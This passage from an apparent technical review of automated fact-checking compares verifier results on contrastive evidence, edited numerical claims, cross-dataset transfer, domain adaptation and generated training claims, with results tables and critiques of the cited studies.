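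The revisions produced 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. In a sample of 100 claims, 48% were about quantities. Annotators added another 163,180 pairs by rewriting evidence from FEVER.

The table compares ALBERT-base after training on FEVER alone and after training on FEVER and VitaminC together. All rows but the last show accuracy.

| Test | FEVER | FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia revisions | 54.78% | 86.26% |
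| Ordinary FEVER | 95.07% | 94.24% |
| Hostile claims from the FEVER 2.0 contest | 62.01% | 68.80% |
| Symmetric test set | 81.18% | 91.57% |
| The 186 adversarial claims from Atanasova and colleagues | 3.33% | 72.04% |
| Contrastive cases in which the prediction changed | 55.53% | 85.89% |

About half of the test pairs from real revisions have the verdict "supported", so a program that always gave that answer would score about 50%. The FEVER-trained verifier did less than five points better, despite scoring 95% on FEVER. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised its score on the revision pairs by 31 points and lowered its FEVER score by less than one point.

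The last row counts changed predictions whether or not they were correct, so a verifier that changed its answer every time would score 100%. The rise in accuracy on real revisions is better evidence that most of the changes were correct.

More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Schuster and colleagues added MNLI, the general collection of sentence pairs, instead of VitaminC, accuracy on real revisions reached only 55.93%. With the training set fixed at 100,000 examples, the verifier did better on the hostile and symmetric sets as VitaminC's share increased.

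The gain on the symmetric set is the least surprising, since the hand-edited part of VitaminC was built the same way. The gain on the adversarial claims, a more independent test, was about 7 points for ALBERT-base and 8 for ALBERT-xlarge.

Results are less encouraging in natural language inference, the related task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding examples with small edits that reverse the label helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases. The benefit of contrastive data may depend largely on which edits are used.

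### Changing the numbers in a claim

Aarnes and Setty edited claims instead of evidence. They used QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims with evidence from fact-checkers, and kept only those rated true or false. The test set has 264 true claims and 615 false ones. They gave the models the correct evidence, so retrieval did not affect the results.

The numbers in the claims were changed in six ways. Three of these edits have two versions, one that keeps a true claim true and another that makes it false.

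| Edit | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | "3.5%" → "three point five percent" | "3.5%" → "thirty-five percent" |
| Approximation | "50 years" → "about 50 years" | "50 years" → "about 5 years" |
| Range | "30 million" → "25–35 million" | "30 million" → "10–15 million" |
| Random number | – | "12 points" → "47 points" |
| Minus sign | – | "5%" → "-5%" |
| Hidden digits | – | "3.5%" → "####" |

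They trained Alibaba's open Qwen3 language models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their main method, QLoRA, compresses the original model, leaves it fixed, and trains small sets of added parameters. For comparison, they tested untuned Qwen3 models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

For true claims that an edit made false, the correct verdict flips from "true" to "false". Accuracy on these claims was:

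| Model and training | Unedited true claims | In words | Approx. | Range | Random | Minus sign | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 86.1% | 92.7% | 93.4% | 90.1% | 39.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 86.1% | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.1% | 53.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 86.4% | 69.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 87.0% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, unedited claims | 95.8% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
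| Qwen3-8B, unedited and edited claims | 93.2% | 96.3% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, unedited and edited claims | 84.9% | 76.9% | 87.1% | 79.0% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.5% |

For true claims that an edit left true, the verdict should stay the same:

| Model and training | In words | Approx. | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 81.4% | 77.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 70.8% | 74.3% |
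| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 87.4% | 80.5% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, unedited claims | 95.8% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, unedited and edited claims | 91.2% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, unedited and edited claims | 82.9% | 89.2% | 89.0% |

These scores exclude answers in the wrong format, which made up about 18% of the untuned Qwen3-8B's answers and 14% of Gemini's on the flipped claims.

The model trained only on unedited claims failed most strikingly. A verifier that got 95.8% of true claims right but ignored the numbers in them would still score 95.8% after edits that keep the claims true, and only 4.2% after edits that make them false. The trained model came close to this pattern. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary training taught it to confirm a claim's wording. But it also recognised about 97% of the false claims, so it could evidently tell true claims from false ones while barely using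 the number. It may have used the claims' subject or style, or the tone of the evidence.

The commercial models' averages understate how well they make ordinary comparisons. Across all six edits that change the correct verdict, GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0% and the best-known tuned version of Qwen3-8B averaged 97.7%. On the four edits that leave a readable, positive number in the claim, they averaged about 90% and 97%. Most of the gap comes from minus signs and hidden digits, which are odd tests. A claim that unemployment "fell to ####" contains no figure to check, so "not enough information" would be a better verdict than "false", but the models could not choose it.

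An earlier experiment by the same researchers helps explain these errors. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) read the reasoning that models wrote before their verdicts. The models often treated a minus sign as a typo and filled in hidden digits from the evidence. A human reader might make the same corrections, but a fact-checker shouldn't certify a claim after correcting it without saying so.

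### Spanish claims and revised evidence

Aarnes and Setty then tested the Qwen3-8B model, tuned on English claims, on 2,633 Spanish ones. On claims that a minus sign had changed from true to false, accuracy rose from 35.29% before tuning to 100% after it. There were only 70 such claims, and the figure before tuning is based on even fewer because the untuned model often gave no readable verdict (75.6% of the time across all the edits that changed the correct verdict). Six correct answers out of 17 would give 35.29%.

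Tuning raised accuracy from 73.71% to 97.07% across all edits that change the correct verdict. Where the verdict should stay the same, accuracy barely changed, from 79.04% to 79.55%, so the tuned model still rejected about one in five true claims. On numerical claims from AVeriTeC, tuning removed the unreadable answers but did not significantly change accuracy on the claims that both the tuned and untuned models answered.

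The tuned model did much worse when the evidence changed instead of the claim. Aarnes and Setty tested it on 5,227 contrastive pairs from VitaminC in which only a number in the evidence decides the verdict. They counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right verdict for both versions of the evidence.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | VitaminC pairs correct | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|
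| None | 84.25% | – |
| QuanTemp, with edited claims | 54.45% | 97.52% |
| VitaminC, with revised evidence | 96.56% | 80.86% |
| Both | 97.15% | 98.20% |

Training on edited claims lowered the score by almost 30 points. The model had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which works when an edit moves the claim away from the evidence but fails when the claim sets a limit. For example, the model accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. Adding a warning about this error to the prompt raised the score only to 69.16%.

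Other differences probably contributed. Each piece of evidence in VitaminC is a single sentence, with a median length of 26 words, compared with 535 in QuanTemp. The untuned model also wrote several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, while the tuned one gave only a verdict. Aarnes and Setty argue that the shorter evidence makes their estimate of the loss conservative, but a disadvantage unrelated to the edits would make the loss look larger. Training on both collections removed the problem without a measured drop in performance on either.

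### Edits missing from the training data

Aarnes and Setty's detailed results only partly support the claim in their summary that the gains extend to unseen types of edit. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly, leaving out one type of edit each time, and tested it on the missing type. Each cell below gives accuracy where the verdict should flip, followed by accuracy where it should stay the same.

| Edit | Untuned | Trained on the other types | Trained on all types |
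|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 69.6%, 87.4% | 62.0%, 93.1% | 96.3%, 91.2% |
| Approximation | 85.1%, 80.5% | 97.8%, 54.0% | 95.7%, 89.2% |
| Range | 82.4%, 85.3% | 95.3%, 65.8% | 95.8%, 93.2% |
| Random number | 87.0%, – | 94.0%, – | 99.5%, – |
| Minus sign | 27.3%, – | 67.3%, – | 98.1%, – |
| Hidden digits | 8.9%, – | 13.4%, – | 100%, – |

The model rejected 97.8% of the false claims containing the approximation "about" without having trained on any. But it also rejected almost half of the true ones, so it was mostly rejecting claims because they contained that word.

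The three edits with both kinds of test have equal numbers of each, so the two figures can be averaged. After training on the other types, the model averages 78%, 76% and 81%, in the order of the table, compared with 79%, 83% and 84% for the untuned model's readable answers. By this measure, training brings no gain on these unseen edits. Minus signs show a clear gain and random numbers a smaller one, but without matching true claims it is impossible to tell how much of either comes from a greater tendency to answer "false".

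Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why narrow training can do harm. Suppose two training sentences with opposite labels describe two children near a woman, and the only difference is that the children are "eating" in one and "drinking" in the other. Every other word appears once with each label, so it seems to carry no information about the label. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on verbs and may then miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

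Training a model on edited examples can leave it with a larger error than training on no edits at all if the edits change only some of the reliable clues. This has been proved for a simplified linear model. Under the proof's assumptions, it happens when the edited clues carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

Their experiments on natural language inference show a similar effect. After training on examples with inserted words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% after the same amount of ordinary training. But it scored only 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, reduced accuracy on other types of edit by less. With the total amount of training data fixed, including more types of edit also improved accuracy on a different dataset.

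Aarnes and Setty offer another argument that their model compares quantities and does not just recognise signs of editing. Tuning improved accuracy by 7.5 points when the new number was within 10% of the original, but by only 2.9 points when it differed by more than 100%. They reason that a model that spotted odd-looking edits should have gained most on the numbers furthest from the original. But the untuned model already scored 96.7% on those, so it had little room to improve. Tuning removed about 62% of its errors on the closest numbers and 88% on the most distant ones, which weakens the argument.

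### Sensitivity and stability

Training a model to ignore small changes can make it miss important ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took models that provably ignored all changes below a certain size, and found changes within that limit that altered what people saw in the picture.

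The number of words changed in a claim is a poor guide to whether its meaning has changed. Rewording "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" as "Halep has never won a Wimbledon title" changes several words but keeps the meaning. Replacing "Wimbledon" with "French Open" changes only the tournament's name, but in June 2019 it would have turned a true claim into a false one, because Halep had won the French Open but not yet Wimbledon. A verifier trained to ignore all changes up to the size of the rewording would also ignore the change of tournament.

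Chen and colleagues found that training a natural language inference model to tolerate synonyms made it more vulnerable to edits that replace a word with its opposite. They trained BERT on sentences with randomly substituted synonyms, then attacked it by searching for substitutions that would produce a wrong answer. Synonym attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time, down from 36.6% with ordinary training, but opposite-word attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time, up from 57.5%. They then trained the model to give a sentence and its synonym version similar internal representations, and to keep the version with an opposite word further away. In the better of two variants, synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time and opposite-word attacks 34.3%. Both rates were lower than with ordinary training, though the model resisted synonym attacks less well than it did after training on random synonyms.

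Making a model more sensitive to these edits can make it less accurate on edited claims that are still true, as prompting experiments in *NumPert* show. When the prompt included an example of each type of edit that changes the verdict, Qwen3-32B recognised 76.5% of false claims with a minus sign, up from 43.1%. But its accuracy on true claims with the number written in words fell from 85.9% to 72.7%. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar trade-off when they reasoned before answering. Without this reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on true edited claims held steady or improved.

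In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. The false claims they tested were scientific claims that were right in their most prominent part but wrong in a less obvious one. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected only 60.6% of the false claims, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83.1%. But Gemini accepted 75.6% of the true claims and Claude only 52.6%. With stricter instructions, Gemini moved towards Claude's balance between the two errors. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a change in how much support Gemini required before accepting a claim, not in how well it could find the mistake.

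Fine-tuning on numerical claims worked better. Averaged over all the relevant edits, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 97.7% where the verdict should flip and from 84.9% to 91.4% where it should stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning had reached 95.8% on the claims that should stay true, so by that comparison the gain in sensitivity lowered accuracy by about four points. Leaving unedited claims out of the training mix reduced the loss to just over one point, though Aarnes and Setty ran each version only once.

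The balance of the training examples seems to matter most. A random replacement always makes a claim false, and a model trained on this edit alone accepted only 18.4% of true claims that gave a correct range. Training on both edits that keep claims true and edits that make them false prevented this. But the edits that preserve meaning change only how a number is written, so it is unclear how the tuned models would handle a completely reworded claim.

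## Transfer to new subjects and kinds of claim

A health agency that wants to check medical rumours may have no labelled claims of its own and have to use a verifier trained on someone else's. Researchers simulate this with *zero-shot transfer*, in which they train a verifier on one dataset and test it on another without training it on any examples from the second. They usually supply the evidence so that failed searches don't cause errors. The test then measures whether, for example, a verifier trained on claims about actors and towns can compare a claim about statins with a medical abstract.

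### Eleven datasets

In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested transfer with 11 datasets built from eight collections. Three collections hold artificial claims based on Wikipedia: FEVER, VitaminC and FoolMeTwice (from a multiplayer game). The other five hold claims they class as natural: Climate-FEVER, SciFact (scientific research), PubHealth (health news), COVID-Fact (a Reddit forum) and FaVIQ (questions from real users). FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact each appear twice, once with selected sentences as evidence and once with a longer passage.

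They trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and tested it on the others. The table gives macro-F1 for the five datasets that have sentence-level evidence and all three verdicts. The last row shows the in-domain score, from training and testing on the same dataset.

| Trained on | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | – | 62.11 | 48.70 | 56.15 | 21.61 |
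| VitaminC | 65.32 | – | 44.40 | 50.55 | 21.97 |
| Climate-FEVER | 24.47 | 20.25 | – | 39.39 | 8.47 |
| SciFact | 24.50 | 29.22 | 32.50 | – | 4.49 |
| PubHealth | 34.41 | 30.67 | 24.18 | 42.03 | – |
| Same dataset | 89.28 | 86.76 | 62.54 | 54.27 | 72.10 |

Across the eight datasets with three verdicts, the best transfer score was on average 20.8% below the in-domain score in relative terms, or about 16 points.

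A verifier trained on FEVER scores 21.61 on PubHealth, compared with 72.10 for in-domain training, and 56.15 on SciFact, compared with 54.27. Both comparisons are misleading. SciFact has only 868 training claims, so its in-domain score is easy to beat. Pan and colleagues raised the FEVER verifier's score to 76.39 by training it further on just 150 SciFact claims, which shows that FEVER training alone left much room for improvement. On PubHealth, where 60% of claims are supported, a program that always answered "supported" would score about 25. Unfamiliar medical vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain why the FEVER-trained verifier scored lower than that.

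### Why artificial claims transferred better

Verifiers trained on natural claims fell an average of 56% from their in-domain score when tested on other natural claims, while those trained on artificial claims fell only 36.9%. This is surprising because FEVER's artificial claims are full of phrases that hint at the verdict, and those hints should be less useful on other datasets.

Pan and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to dataset size. FEVER has 145,327 training claims and VitaminC has 370,653, while the natural datasets in the table have between 868 and 8,370. To test this, they cut every training set to 800 examples and concluded that training on natural claims then transferred slightly better than training on artificial ones.

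The scores don't support that conclusion. Several of them match what a program would get by giving every claim the same verdict:

| 800 training examples from | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 19.64 | 24.57 |
| VitaminC | 20.04 | 24.98 |
| Climate-FEVER | 17.24 | 2.51 |
| None: always "supported" | about 20.0 | about 25.0 |
| None: always "not enough information" | about 17.3 | about 2.6 |

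The FEVER-trained verifier scored 16.68 on FEVER itself, where giving the same verdict every time would score 16.67. So 800 examples were too few for RoBERTa-large to learn anything useful from FEVER. This test can't show which kind of claim is better for training, because the ranking depends largely on which verdict each model repeated.

In a more informative experiment, they trained a verifier on a random part of FEVER, sized to match a set of generated claims. For SciFact that would be about 5,200 claims, if they used each training example once. The verifier scored 47.57 on SciFact, compared with 56.15 after training on all of FEVER, so the amount of training data matters. But it scored higher than the verifiers trained on Climate-FEVER's 6,140 claims (39.39) and PubHealth's 8,370 (42.03). FEVER's mix of verdicts may also help. Each verdict accounts for at least a fifth of its claims,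 whereas only 11% of Climate-FEVER's claims are refuted and only 4% of PubHealth's lack enough information.

### Verdicts, evidence and labelling errors

A transfer score mixes the effect of a new subject with the effects of new rules for verdicts and evidence.

The "not enough information" verdict causes much of the difficulty in transfer. When Pan and colleagues left claims with that verdict out of both training and testing, the FEVER-trained verifier scored 87.37 on SciFact, 80.21 on Climate-FEVER and 58.25 on PubHealth. These scores are higher than those with three verdicts, only partly because guessing is easier with two. In the three-verdict transfer tests, refuted claims had the lowest F1 on all eight datasets, probably because verifiers, like human annotators, had trouble telling them from claims that lacked enough information.

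Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) show how large this effect can be in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*. They gave a FEVER-trained verifier the correct abstract for each SciFact claim, and its F1 was only 21.01 because it answered "not enough information" far too often. Changing only the threshold for that answer raised F1 to 67.80, while training on SciFact itself gave 77.70. About 47 of the 57 points lost in transfer therefore came from a badly placed threshold. Setting the threshold required labelled SciFact claims, however, so the 67.80 isn't strictly a zero-shot score. *FactCG* (2025) similarly tunes a separate threshold for each dataset in its benchmark.

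Training on longer evidence also hurt transfer. Pan and colleagues trained one verifier on FEVER claims with selected sentences and another on the same claims with whole paragraphs. Even on SciFact claims with long passages, the verifier trained on paragraphs scored 22.09, while the one trained on sentences scored 44.98. Without the "not enough information" verdict, the scores were much closer, at 72.29 and 75.12, so most of this loss also seems to involve that verdict.

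Some datasets use a different kind of evidence. In PubHealth, it is the judgement that journalists wrote after checking the claim, which a verifier trained on encyclopaedia sentences has not been trained to interpret. The possible verdicts also vary between datasets. Among those in the cross-benchmark study by Usmanova and colleagues, AVeriTeC has a label for conflicting evidence that SciFact lacks.

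Finally, the labels may be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and found that 117 (6.7%) were mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, the macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among the nine models ranked. They inspected only examples on which at least one language model had disagreed with the label, so the corrections probably favour language models somewhat. Even so, label errors on this scale could explain much of a modest transfer loss.

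### Claims derived from real questions

*FAVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to changing only the kind of claim. Its 188,000 claims were built from questions people had typed into Google. Many of these questions have two reasonable readings. Someone who asks when a film was made may want the year of filming, 2000, or the year of release, 2001. Software turned each correct pairing of reading and year into a true claim, then swapped the years to produce false ones. A second set of claims pairs ordinary questions with either the right answer or a plausible wrong answer from a question-answering system.

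Like FEVER, FaVIQ uses Wikipedia as evidence. It has only two verdicts, and its claims are split nearly evenly between them, so guessing scores about 50%. People labelled a sample with 95% accuracy.

| Verifier | FEVER | FaVIQ, ambiguous questions | FaVIQ, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on FEVER, claim only | 79% | 51.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained on FEVER, with retrieved passages | 90% | 55.7% | 61.2% |
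| Trained on FaVIQ, with retrieved passages | 67% | 64.9% | 74.6% |

The claim-only classifier falls almost to chance, so the wording patterns it learned from FEVER barely help here. Reading the retrieved passages adds only 4 to 10 points.

These verifiers had to search for evidence, and the search caused 38% of the 50 errors that Park and colleagues examined. But Pan and colleagues gave their FEVER-trained verifier a passage that software had chosen as containing the answer, and it still scored only 61.64 on the claims from ambiguous questions. A manual check found the software right about 70% of the time, so some errors were unavoidable no matter how good the verifier was. The verifier is probably responsible for most of the rest. These claims require it to distinguish between two closely related facts. For example, one claim says that the Bellagio hotel in Las Vegas opened in May 1996,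 which is when construction began.

Training on FaVIQ also transferred better than training on FEVER to claims that professionals had checked. On Snopes claims, a FaVIQ-trained verifier reached 68.2% and a FEVER-trained one 61.6%. Always giving the most common verdict would score 60.1%, barely below the FEVER-trained verifier. On SciFact, the FaVIQ-trained verifier reached 74.7% and the FEVER-trained one 70.0%. Park and colleagues adjusted the balance between the two verdicts using labelled claims from each target dataset, so these results are also not purely zero-shot.

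### Adapting to a subject without labelled claims

*Domain adaptation* uses unlabelled material from the new subject to adjust a system trained on the old one. Karisani and Ji (2024), in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, tested it on a full system with a retriever and a verifier. They split two collections by subject instead of testing transfer between datasets, because the datasets' labels differ. They used Google's text classifier to help sort MultiFC claims into arts, business, politics, sensitive subjects and miscellany, and Snopes claims into news and general.

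They use adversarial training to adapt the retriever. They train a retriever on labelled claims from the old subject, copy it, and adjust the copy on unlabelled claims from the new subject. During this adjustment, they train a second model to distinguish the old subject's embeddings from the new subject's, and train the copy to make the two indistinguishable. They then repeat the procedure for the documents.

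The verifier's training loss has an extra term that grows when its internal representations of the two subjects vary in different ways. The verifier is also trained on each example twice, once with the claim first and once with the evidence first, because language models can fail to treat "A studied at B" and "B is A's alma mater" as equivalent.

| Training subject → test subject | Refuted in training | Refuted in test | Macro-F1 without and with adaptation |
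|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellany → arts | 67% | 91% | 59.0 → 59.5 |
| Politics → arts | 67% | 91% | 61.0 → 61.5 |
| Miscellany → business | 67% | 52% | 58.3 → 60.5 |
| Politics → business | 67% | 52% | 57.3 → 60.3 |
| Miscellany → sensitive | 67% | 71% | 60.7 → 64.8 |
| Politics → sensitive | 67% | 71% | 60.5 → 64.3 |
| Snopes general → news | 63% | 64% | 38.3 → 44.0 |
| Snopes news → general | 64% | 63% | 39.1 → 43.5 |

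Adaptation helped in every case, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. The gains were smallest where the share of refuted claims changed most, a pattern Karisani and Ji don't remark on. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' warning that making two populations look alike can do harm when their proportions of labels differ. If 67% of one set is refuted and 91% of the other, matching them perfectly would put some refuted claims where supported ones belong. Eight comparisons are too few to establish that this explains the smaller gains.

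Most of the benefit came from the verifier. On MultiFC, the adapted retriever scored 0.784 on a standard measure of how well it ranked evidence, compared with 0.685 for one trained only on the old subject. But when Karisani and Ji removed the retriever's adaptation from the full system in two of the eight cases, macro-F1 fell by only 0.3 points. Removing the verifier's methods lowered it by 1.1 and 3.1 points. The full system beat the best existing adaptation methods by an average of just 1.3 points on MultiFC and 1.7 on Snopes.

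The labels limit what these results mean for newsrooms. MultiFC has 179 ratings, and Karisani and Ji counted "true" as supported and everything else as refuted. A claim that fact-checkers rated "mostly true" would therefore count as refuted.

### Language models pretrained on the subject

Another remedy is to start from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text about the new subject. Pan and colleagues replaced BERT with BioBERT, pretrained on biology papers, and SciBERT, pretrained on research papers more generally. They then trained all three on FEVER or VitaminC. Average macro-F1 across the climate, science and health tests rose from about 29 with BERT to 35 with BioBERT and 33 with SciBERT.

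A stronger general model can outperform a weaker one with subject knowledge. After training on FEVER with selected sentences, BERT scored 39.72 on SciFact, slightly more than BioBERT (38.36) or SciBERT (39.46). RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with no special scientific training, scored 56.15 on the same test.

Chundru and Biswas (*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026) report a much larger benefit. They trained PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on medical papers, and DeBERTa-v3, a general model, on 484 SciFact examples. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen refuted claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one. PubMedBERT reached 0.808 and DeBERTa-v3 reached 0.582, where chance is 0.5.

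The test set had only 106 examples, and DeBERTa may have failed to train. On a general dataset in the same study, it learned almost nothing from 2,100 examples and needed about 5,300 to reach an F1 of 0.70. Subject pretraining may help mainly by reducing the number of labelled claims a model needs. That would still be valuable in medicine, where labelling requires experts, but many subjects have no specialised model.

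### Real and generated training claims

A newsroom that can label a few claims may not need a specialised model. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned verifiers trained on FEVER on 150 claims from the target dataset, 50 for each verdict.

They also tried replacing human-written claims with generated ones. They trained BART, a language model that produces text, to write a FEVER claim from a piece of evidence and a requested verdict. They then gave it evidence from the target dataset and asked for supported, refuted and undecidable claims, six for each piece of evidence. These are the macro-F1 scores for RoBERTa-large:

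| Training data | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 48.70 | 56.15 | 21.61 |
| FEVER, then 150 target claims | 51.84 | 76.39 | 40.90 |
| 150 target claims only | 10.75 | 33.38 | 43.62 |
| Generated claims | 51.67 | 54.63 | 69.82 |
| Generated claims, then 150 target claims | 52.80 | 59.00 | 70.45 |
| Full target training set | 62.54 | 54.27 | 72.10 |

A small labelled sample helps a lot on SciFact and PubHealth, but training the verifier on FEVER first did not improve its results on PubHealth.

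Pan and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.9% from generated claims, but nearly all of it comes from PubHealth. On the other four tests, two of which use longer passages, the average gain is about 1.5 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that PubHealth benefited because the generated claims include many "not enough information" examples, which PubHealth's training set lacks. Training on PubHealth's long, journalistic evidence may also have helped.

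The generated labels are unreliable. Two people checked 90 claims from each of four datasets and found that about 30% didn't match the requested verdict. Many of the claims were also trivial, such as "Gilbert Rothschild was a person". These faults may explain why a verifier trained first on generated claims and then on 150 real ones scored only 59.00 on SciFact, 17 points less than one trained first on FEVER.

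Wright and colleagues used medical knowledge to produce better false claims. They turned sentences that cite other papers into claims and used the cited abstracts as evidence. To make a false version of a claim, their software replaced a medical term with similar ones from a reference database, then kept the version that a separate model judged most contradictory. Training on these claims gave an F1 of about 71 on SciFact, far above the 21.01 from training on FEVER alone, but only about 3 points above the FEVER verifier with its threshold reset.

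Removing bad examples with stricter filtering can mean discarding much of the generated data. *MiniCheck* (2024) used a language model to write documents that were not supposed to support a given claim, then discarded the 53% that GPT-4 judged to support it anyway.

Generated data works best when it targets a known weakness. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 training examples that require combining facts from several documents, and added them to a general training set for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Macro-F1 rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, two collections of complex claims, but only from 86.5 to 87.5 on SciFact. The benefit also depends on the starting model. In *SynClaimEval* (2025), training on generated claims improved a Llama model on similar test data, but a Qwen model that was already stronger scored lower after training than before.

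### Newer verifiers

Recent language models transfer much better than RoBERTa when the choice is between two verdicts. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER alone, leaving out claims without enough information. It reached an accuracy of 96.2% on FEVER, 90.0% on SciFact, 84.5% on Climate-FEVER and 87.9% on Check-COVID, a collection of claims about the pandemic. On the three new subjects, its accuracy was 7, 15 and 5 points higher than the untuned model's. In *Reasoning-CV* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering also beat GPT-4o on SciFact and VitaminC without training on either.

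Task-specific training may not be necessary. Seo and colleagues gave o1 nine solved examples from outside the test datasets, and it reached a macro-F1 of 93.2 on their corrected SciFact claims. *SciClaims* (2025) reports that a language model not trained for verification scored well below specially trained verifiers on FEVER but came much closer on SciFact and Climate-FEVER. One would expect this difference if part of a high FEVER score comes from learning patterns specific to that dataset.

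High accuracy on a new subject doesn't prove that the model is using the evidence. When Deng and colleagues deleted the cited evidence, the untuned Llama kept about half of its SciFact accuracy and the FEVER-trained one kept about 90%. Ordinary training had made the model less dependent on the evidence, perhaps because no training example required it to withhold a verdict. Some of its success on scientific claims may therefore come from memory. Deng and colleagues largely fixed this by also training on claims without the gold evidence, but this lowered accuracy on Climate-FEVER from 84.5% to 74.9%.

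Transfer is still poor when "not enough information" is one of the choices. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) trained Mistral-7B on 1,008 examples from either SciFact or HealthVer, a collection of health claims, and tested each version on both datasets.

| Trained on | Macro-F1 on SciFact | Macro-F1 on HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 |
| HealthVer | 69.3 | 65.2 |

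Both datasets draw their evidence from medical research, so a change of subject probably does not explain the drop to 44.4. Kumar found that every SciFact claim labelled "not enough information" came with an empty evidence field, so the model could identify these claims perfectly from the empty field alone. In HealthVer, claims with this label come with relevant but inconclusive evidence, and the model's F1 for the label fell from 100 to 20.1.

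Transfer lowered scores on refuted claims in both directions, so Kumar goes too far in arguing that the one-sided collapse rules out a change of domain as the cause. On SciFact, the model trained on HealthVer had an F1 of 55.7 for refuted claims, compared with 78.6 for the model trained on SciFact. On HealthVer, the SciFact-trained model scored 52.9 and the HealthVer-trained model 61.7. Some of these losses may come from "not enough information" claims that the models wrongly labelled as refuted, which lowers precision. The rest suggests that even closely related medical datasets differ in ways that affect how well a model recognises false claims.

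## Finding evidence for unfamiliar claims

A deployed fact-checker has to find its own evidence, and even a verifier that reasons correctly will give the wrong verdict if the search returns the wrong text. Usmanova and colleagues describe a system that checked a correct claim that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic Covid-19 by 90%. The search returned a passage about a different group in the trial, for which the figure was 70%, and the system understandably answered "refuted".

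### Searching by words and by meaning

With its usual settings, the word-matching formula BM25 gives each document the score

score = Σ w(t) × 2.5f / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75L))

The sum covers every word t in the claim. The weight w(t) is higher for words that appear in few documents. The number of times the word appears in the document is f, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. In a document of average length, a word that appears once adds its weight to the score, while a word that appears ten times adds only about 2.2 times its weight. In a document twice as long, a word that appears once adds 0.69 times its weight. TF-IDF is an older method based on the same idea.

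Keyword search does not match synonyms. If a claim uses the word "inhibits", an abstract reporting that a drug "suppresses" tumour growth does not score higher for it. Embedding-based search can match the two words, but an embedding model learns which texts belong together from its training data, which may contain few jokes or hashtags paired with scientific papers.

Informal claims can defeat both methods. One post in Usmanova and colleagues' error analysis reads "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". The post shared no words with the relevant abstract, and the search returned an unrelated one about sea-surface temperature.

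### The AVeriTeC contests

The AVeriTeC contests test search and verdicts together on natural claims, since a correct verdict counts only with adequate evidence.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 21 | 7 |
| Test claims | 1,000 up to December 2021 and 1,215 up to August 2023 | 1,000 from 2024 |
| Language models | Any | Open models on one graphics card, averaging a minute or less per claim |
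| Evidence test | Word overlap (METEOR) | Judgement by a language model |
| Winning score | 63% | 33% |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20% |

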